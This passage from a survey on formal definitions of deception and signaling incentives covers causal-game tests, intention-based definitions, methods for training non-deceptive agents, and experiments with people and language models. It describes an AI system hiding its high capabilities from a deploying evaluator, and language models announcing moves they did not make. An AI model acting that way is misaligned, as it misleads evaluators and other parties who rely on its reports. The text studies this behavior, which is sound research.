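Besides giving false positives, the pattern can miss a motive if agents don't play WD strategies. For example, it misses the indifferent think tank's reason to send an honest report instead of a blank message, which the counterfactual test detects.

Under the counterfactual test, S can have an incentive to deceive even when it gains nothing by deceiving. At $t = g = 6$, S gets 6 from either message when V is L, so it would do equally well by telling the truth. It still has an incentive to deceive under the test, because some other strategy, such as always sending l, would be worse for it.

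The test can also miss signals that S has good reason to send. Suppose a seller knows the quality and age of an item and honestly reports them to an appraiser, who has to guess both. Each agent gets 1 only if both guesses are right. If the appraiser could see the quality, the seller would still influence its decision by reporting the age, so the second condition fails for quality. It fails for age for the same reason. The test therefore finds no incentive to signal either one, unless the modeler combines them into a single variable. The path analysis can identify each separately as a key variable.

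An option that S never uses can change the test's result. In the running game with $t = 2$ and $g = 1$, suppose S could also arrange, without lowering its own payoff, for R to receive a bonus of 2 for guessing H. S doesn't need the bonus, because honest messages already lead R to make the guess S prefers. But if R saw V, S could still use the bonus to make R guess H when V is L, so S would still have an incentive to influence R. The second condition then fails, and S no longer has an incentive to signal according to the test. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to separate the motives when S's influence has two purposes.

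### Comparing the same case under different strategies

The test must compare R's decisions under two strategies case by case, because their overall frequencies can be the same. In the SmartVault game, an R that guesses by flipping a coin would say that the diamond is in the vault half the time, and so would an R that can see inside. But when the diamond is missing, the R that guesses is sometimes wrong, while the R that can see inside never is.

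An ordinary MAID doesn't support such comparisons, because its arrows needn't represent causes and its decisions may be random. Hammond and colleagues addressed this with causal games, in which every arrow represents a causal effect. A *structural* causal game also moves all randomness into extra chance variables, so that every other variable is a fixed function of its parents. A modeler can then hold those chance variables constant, change S's strategy, and see what R would have done.

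The influence test also holds R's strategy fixed when determining whether S's alternative strategy is worse, but lets R adjust to that alternative when determining whether R would behave differently.

In the informative equilibrium of the job-market game, for example, workers get 4 on average. Hammond and colleagues consider replacing the worker's choice with a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. If the firm doesn't adjust, workers get only 3.75, which meets the first half of the influence test. If the firm knows about the lottery, it can't infer temperament from a degree and hires everyone, which meets the second half. But workers then get 4.25, more than in the equilibrium. The lottery therefore counts as evidence that workers have an incentive to influence the firm, although they would be better off if they all gave up that influence. The final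 result doesn't depend on the lottery, because sending everyone to university also meets both halves of the test and gives workers only 3.5.

### Deception defined through intention and belief

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) revised the definition of deception, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the new version. S deceives R about a proposition if S intentionally causes R's decision, R falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. The definition still relies only on behavior. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

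In the paper's example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and either defends or retreats. R sees this choice and decides whether to attack, but wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and R attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending, whereas retreating would provoke an attack and leave it with 1.

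When S is weak, R acts as though S were strong. R would have attacked if it had known that S was weak, so it has a false belief. S causes this belief intentionally, because a weak S would rather retreat and get 3 if R were certain not to attack. S also doesn't believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its type. By the same reasoning, it doesn't believe that it is weak, so the third condition requires only that S lack the belief it produces in R.

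*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a fuller definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative action would be just as good once that outcome was guaranteed. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

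The paper also proves a graphical criterion for models with one decision. A graph allows an agent to intend an outcome exactly when a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If we hold R's strategy fixed, we can treat R's decision as a chance event, so S can intend it only if the graph has a path $D_S$ → $D_R$ → $U_S$. The SmartVault game has no arrow from $D_R$ to $U_S$, so S can't intend what R does, and the revised definition doesn't count S's behavior as deception. The revised definition therefore restores a requirement of the 2007 signaling pattern, that a path run from R's decision to S's utility.

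It also resolves the case in which S lies half the time at $t = g = 6$. Telling the truth is already just as good for S without any guarantee, so S doesn't intend R's mistaken guess.

The revised definition doesn't require S to care about V. At $t = 0$, a seller who always claims high quality has no motive to signal quality, but still deceives an appraiser who naively believes the claim. Denying the intelligence report also still seems to count as deception. At $p = 0.3$, S denies the report to prevent a launch, and R acts as though no attack were coming. If an attack is coming, R's belief is false. S doesn't share that belief, since it would deny the report whatever it learned about the contents.

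In 2022, Ward and colleagues expected that basing the definition on honesty would exclude cases like this. They call an agent honest if it accurately signals its own beliefs, and truthful if it accurately signals the facts. They warned that honesty is a weaker guarantee than truthfulness, because a system could manipulate its own beliefs and then report them honestly.

Sahbane and colleagues also use the definition to train agents that don't deceive. One method deletes the edge $D_S$ → $D_R$ during training, so that S can't learn to influence R. In the war game, S then learns to defend only when strong. Against an R that responds to S's actions, S's expected utility falls from 2.9 to 2.8, and R's rises from 0.9 to 1.

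But deleting the arrow prevents honest signals too. In the second game, R tries to guess which of three values V has. S is usually rewarded when R is right, but 10% of the time it can get a higher reward by making R guess a particular wrong value. With the arrow deleted, S has no way to affect its reward and learns nothing. The other method, shielding, checks each new policy and rejects any it finds deceptive, which lets S learn to report V honestly. The check goes through every possible case and requires a safe policy to start from, so it may be impractical in larger games.

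### When S is wrong about the game

All of these tests assume that both agents know which game they are playing. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption in their extended MAIDs. In their example, a human evaluator, R, decides whether to deploy an AI system, S. S has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it chooses which level to show. R can already see S's actual capabilities and is testing whether S is honest. S gets 1 if R deploys it and −1 if not. R gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

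S wrongly believes that R can't see S's capabilities and that R wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. S therefore always shows low capabilities and expects R to deploy it every time. When S's capabilities are actually high, R sees the deception and refuses to deploy it. S gets 0.8 on average, but would have gotten 1 by being honest.

In the actual game, R observes the key variable, so S has no incentive to signal it under the counterfactual test. In the game S believes it is playing, S has an incentive under the same test both to signal its capabilities and to deceive R about them. We therefore have to apply the test to S's model of the game to explain why S hides its capabilities, but we need the actual game to find out whether hiding them benefits S.

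Foxabbott and colleagues represent this with one diagram for the actual game and another for each agent's beliefs, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Nash equilibrium works poorly here. R is certain that S's version of the game is wrong, so any plan R makes for that version, even a random one, counts as a best response. S then has no reason to expect R to behave sensibly.

The proposed method starts from the deepest level of belief and works upward. Suppose S thinks that R expects an honest report. In S's version of the game, R's best response is to deploy only systems that show low capabilities, so S's best response is to always show low capabilities. The actual R can predict this, and deploys S only when what S shows is true. Each agent responds optimally to what it believes about the other.

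### Definitions based on effects and observable acts

Some recent work defines deception without referring to intention, but more narrowly than the 2022 test does. *AI Deception* (2025) calls a signal deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favor. Under this definition, too, the SmartVault game involves no deception, because nothing R does benefits S. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats deception in the social deduction game *Among Us* as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes.

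*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) supports focusing on the receiver's decisions. It computes equilibria for a game in which one player has private information but only partly controls the signal the other sees. The informed player shapes its opponent's beliefs to influence decisions at critical points, rather than simply making the opponent as wrong or as uncertain as possible. A measure based only on how wrong R's beliefs are could therefore miss the deception that matters most to S.

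*Four Bridges* (2026) classifies deception from a record of what agents say, without calculating an equilibrium. In its game, one agent receives a private briefing about which room is deadly. The classification depends on how clearly that agent warned the others and whether it steered anyone toward the room. Endorsing someone else's plan to send an agent there counts as deceptive only if the informed agent had given no warning. This method is much easier to apply to a transcript than a counterfactual test is, but its rules were written for this game, and the same act could count as deceptive whether the agent wanted someone to enter the room or was just careless.

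## How people and language models signal in experiments

An agent with a WD strategy ignores information that makes no difference to its utility. Antos and Pfeffer wrote in 2008 that it was unclear whether people behave this way, and they planned an experiment to find out. Other researchers' experiments are relevant to that question and also test two assumptions behind the running game: that receivers discount messages from senders who have something to gain, and that lying does not in itself lower the sender's utility.

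### Senders reveal too much and receivers believe too much

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had 92 students at UCLA play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game, and published the study as Cai and Wang (2006). V was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability. The sender saw V and sent one of these numbers, or let a computer pick one at random from a set. The receiver then chose a whole number $a$ from 1 to 9. With a bias of $d$, their payoffs in points were

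$$U_R = 110 - 10\,|V - a|^{1.4} \qquad U_S = 110 - 10\,|V + d - a|^{1.4}$$

No two students met more than once, and both students in each pair saw the true value after each round. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment.

| Bias $d$ | V and message: predicted / found | Message and action: predicted / found | V and action: predicted / found |
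|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As Crawford and Sobel predicted, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more than they would in any equilibrium, a pattern economists call overcommunication. At a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, so the receiver should always choose 5.

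Receivers averaged 65.84 points at that bias, but would have averaged 71.59 by always choosing 5. A receiver who interpreted the messages correctly could have done better still, because they contained information. For example, when the message was 5, V averaged only 3.25. The experiment is therefore clearest as evidence against the assumption that receivers discount messages from interested senders enough. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls this kind of excess trust credulity. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning, even over 31 rounds. Their experiment doesn't test WD strategies, because V affects the sender's payoff at every bias.

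Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found much the same with 118 students in Taiwan, in a game where V ranged from 1 to 5. With no bias, only 8 of 245 messages were false. With a bias of 2, where babbling is again the only equilibrium, the correlation between V and the message was 0.39. Senders averaged 40.58 points, compared with 49.00 under babbling, and receivers averaged 78.27, compared with 80.80.

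The same students then played a simpler game in which V was 1, 2 or 3. At a bias of 1, where babbling is the only equilibrium in this game, the correlation between V and the message was 0.24. Practice might explain part of the drop, since everyone played the simpler game second. But the correlation changed little between the first and second halves of either game, so the game's simplicity probably mattered more.

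### Limited strategic reasoning

One explanation for overcommunication is that people think only a few steps ahead. Vincent Crawford applied this idea to communication in 2003, using what economists call a level-k model. A level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender does what is best against a level-0 receiver, a level-1 receiver does what is best against a level-1 sender, and so on. In Hsieh and Wang's simpler game with a bias of 1, the levels behave as follows:

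| Level | Messages when V is 1, 2, 3 | Actions after messages 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 2 |

By level 2, the sender always sends 3 and the receiver always responds with 2, which is babbling. A population of mixed levels overcommunicates even if nobody minds lying, because level-0 and level-1 messages still depend on V.

Hsieh and Wang classified 14% of senders as level 0, 39% as level 1 and 47% as level 2 in the game with five values. In the game with three values, the shares were 12%, 25% and 63%. Hsieh and Wang suggest that senders expected receivers to think further ahead when the game was simpler. An aversion to lying would not obviously produce this shift toward level 2.

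A good fit does not prove that a level-k model is right, though. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of their subjects to a type, but they also got a good fit from a model in which people have correct beliefs about each other and make random errors.

Experience can also increase exaggeration. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private preferences compete to influence one receiver. The senders revealed more than equilibrium predicts, but they exaggerated more as the experiment went on. A fixed aversion to lying can't explain this change on its own.

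In the running game at the default payoffs, limited reasoning can explain very little honesty. A level-1 sender always sends h, so a level-1 receiver always guesses L. A sender who truthfully sends l is either at level 0 or has a reason other than its payoff to tell the truth. Games with only two values of V are therefore useful for detecting an aversion to lying.

### Aversion to lying

In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) used a game with two values, two messages and two actions. Senders lied more often when they gained more from it and when the receiver lost less. Senders who cared only about their own money would ignore the receiver's loss, so some evidently cared about the receiver too. They also had another reason for honesty, since people were less willing to benefit at someone else's expense by lying than to get the same outcome without lying.

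We can write the two motives as separate terms. Suppose a sender lies only if

$$G > c + \alpha L$$

where $G$ is the sender's gain, $L$ is the receiver's loss, $c$ is the sender's dislike of lying and $\alpha$ is how much it cares about the receiver's loss. In the running game at the default payoffs, a believed lie gains S 4 and costs R 1. If $c = 3$ and $\alpha = 2$, S tells the truth, because $3 + 2$ is more than 4. If S could choose R's guess directly, no lie would be necessary and $c$ would drop out. S would then choose H, because 4 is more than 2. Gneezy's comparison tests for $c$ in this way, and the result contradicts the assumption that lying is free.

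It is less clear whether people weigh a lie against its benefits. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik showed in 2009 that Gneezy's results also fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome. In such a population, changing the payoffs would affect how many people prefer the outcome of the lie, but not how much anyone minds lying.

### Comparing the two explanations

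In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tested both explanations on 240 students in Hong Kong. V was Blue or Green with equal probability. S could send "Blue", "Green" or "Either", and R then chose X, Y or Z. The table gives S's payoff followed by R's.

| R's choice | Payoffs when V is Blue | Payoffs when V is Green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 / 80 | 30 / 10 |
| Y | 10 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
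| Z | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

If R always learned V, it would choose Y when V is Green, and S would get 10. S could get 30 instead by sending the message it uses for Blue. In the only equilibrium outcome, R learns nothing and chooses Z, so both get 50. In the main experiment, with 160 of the students, receivers averaged 57.56, which is more than 50, so they learned something from the messages.

When V was Blue, senders sent "Blue" 93% of the time. When it was Green, they sent "Either" 53% of the time, "Blue" 43% and "Green" 4%. "Either" is true, but sending it doesn't show that a sender is honest, because a selfish sender who thinks R is naive and takes messages literally would also choose it. Such an R would respond to "Either" with Z, which gives S 50, and to a false "Blue" with X, which gives S 30.

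Many receivers were naive. After "Either", 49% chose Z, although V was Green 92% of the time when senders chose this message. Choosing Y would have earned them about $0.92 \times 80 + 0.08 \times 10 = 74.4$ on average, instead of 50.

To find out what senders were thinking, Lafky and colleagues put the 160 students in teams of two. Teammates wrote to each other about how they expected the other side to behave and what they would do in response. Each then chose a message, and a computer picked one of the two. Most of the truthful messages were the best choice given what the sender expected, but few senders had the expectations that equilibrium requires. Students knew whether a round would count toward the other team's pay and behaved much the same whether or not it did, so concern for the other side made little difference.

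The same students also played matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The sender could first announce which side they would play, H or T. Senders announced H in 64% of cases when they played H and in 62% when they played T, so receivers could learn almost nothing from the announcements. Senders averse to lying would have announced their real choices. Receivers averaged 30.63, close to the equilibrium payoff of 30.

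The last task had no receiver. Each student saw two dice rolls, was asked to report the lower one, and earned 10 points times the number reported. Students' honesty in this task only weakly predicted their honesty in the games with a receiver. Based on this result and the senders' stated expectations, Lafky and colleagues favored limited reasoning over an aversion to lying as the explanation for senders' honesty. The main weakness of their evidence is that senders who wanted to be honest might have described expectations that justified honesty.

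### Acting on information that doesn't affect one's pay

The dice task comes closest to answering Antos and Pfeffer's question, because the pay depends on the report, not the dice. In the original version, published by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi in 2013, some people told the truth and others lied without claiming the maximum. People therefore do act on information that does not affect their pay.

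However, these people may be playing WD strategies. If lying bothers them, the dice affect their utility, just as V does in the running game when there is a penalty for lying. An experimenter controls what people earn but can't control what else they care about, so a modeler who draws the diagram from money alone will leave out the arrow from the dice to their utility.

Ya'akov Gal, who helped discover the four reasoning patterns, later studied disclosure in negotiations. In *A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2014), two players on a board of colored squares each try to reach a goal. Each step uses up a chip of the square's color, and each player lacks one or two chips that the other has. Each player's goal is equally likely to be in either of two places, and only that player knows which. Both first decide whether to reveal their goals,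 and can't lie about them. One player then proposes a trade, and the other can make a counteroffer after rejecting it. Players get 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over, and lose 10 for every square they fall short.

The participants were 260 students and 143 online workers. Peled and colleagues describe an equilibrium for one board in which neither player reveals their goal, and an equilibrium for a second board in which both do. People behaved similarly on both boards. On the first, they hid their goals and asked for more chips than they needed in 63% of games. On the second, players who lacked one chip did the same in 65% of games, and players who lacked two did so in 56%. This is weaker evidence against equilibrium play than it looks, because Peled and colleagues also show the second board has an equilibrium in which neither player reveals their goal.

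People's responses to offers more clearly contradict the assumption that they use only information relevant to their own payoffs. In equilibrium, a player accepts any final offer that gives it a gain. But when an agent programmed to play equilibrium strategies made final offers worth an average of 25 points to the person and 215 to itself, people rejected 54% of them. They were responding to the other side's gain, which didn't affect their own score. This reading treats points as the payoffs, but participants received fixed compensation, so rejecting an offer cost them no money.

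Another agent, which learned from records of human play, made more generous offers. People accepted 83% of its final offers, compared with 63% of those from other people. It also took advantage of people who revealed their goals. On average, its first offers favored itself by 14 points when people had done so and favored the other player by 3 points when they had not.

### Language models that state what they will play

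Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, had eight language models play games with two players and two actions. The model chose an action and then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. The prompts did not ask for deception. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the action the model had not chosen. They ran each condition 144 times per model, and the table gives the percentage of runs with a deceptive message.

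| Model | Matching pennies | Stag hunt | All payoffs zero | Other player has already chosen | Told that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 5 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 22 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 28 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
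| Llama 3 70b | 49 | 42 | 22 | 17 | 40 |

The last two columns are also for matching pennies. Five models deceived significantly more in ordinary matching pennies than when all payoffs were zero or when the other player had already chosen, so they lied more when it could help them.

But most models were still more honest than equilibrium predicts. In matching pennies, an announcement should reveal nothing, so if every message names an action, half of them should be false. Llama 3 70b came close to that proportion, while GPT-3.5 Turbo always told the truth when it named an action, so an opponent who believed it would have won each of those rounds.

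The condition with zero payoffs tests whether senders ignore irrelevant information. Nothing depends on the model's action or its message, so under a WD strategy the two would be unrelated, and half of the messages naming an action would again be false. The models sent false messages far less often, which suggests that they described their own actions accurately by default. However, messages that named no action counted as honest, so the counts somewhat overstate this tendency.

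In the stag hunt, both players do best if they both choose A, but B is safer. Language models announced A and then played B in 164 runs, and announced B and then played A in only 8. This matches Aumann's doubt about promises, since a player who intends to play B may still want the other to play A.

### Newer models in Crawford and Sobel's game

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, along with four newer reasoning models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Each model received a value of V between 0 and 1, its bias $b$ and both sides' payoffs, then wrote a message. The full study collected 39,569 messages. The table shows how informative they were, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. It omits Llama-3.3-70B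 because 16.4% of its messages were in the wrong format.

| Bias $b$ | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Predicted informativeness | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported $V + b$ instead of $V$, though. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of $V + b$. Telling the models to maximize their payoff instead of telling them that honesty mattered made almost no difference. If the number is a claim about $V$, it is false, so an aversion to lying can't explain these reports. But a bare number could also be a recommendation to R, and $V + b$ is exactly what S wants R to do.

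In a level-k model, a level-1 sender reports $V + b$ and expects the receiver to believe it. The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure that estimated $V$ from all the messages, so it could learn to subtract the bias. The models therefore gained nothing by exaggerating, and the study doesn't test whether a language model would discount a message from a biased sender.

Some models can produce the equilibrium messages. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%, and the four older models almost never. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of messages. The other models may have been reproducing a known formula for whatever number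 they received.

No model adopted the equilibrium without this hint, and doing so would have increased the sender's loss with this receiver. At a bias of 0.12, a sender that reports $V + b$ loses 0.014 on average, because the receiver works out V exactly. It would lose about 0.050 if it reported only which of the two equilibrium intervals contains V. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that it is still unknown how the models behave when vagueness benefits the sender.

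A better test would tell the sender how the receiver will respond. If the receiver subtracts $b$ from every number, a sender averse to lying would still report $V$, while one that wants the highest payoff would report $V + 2b$. The same instruction would work with people and wouldn't require them to explain their motives.
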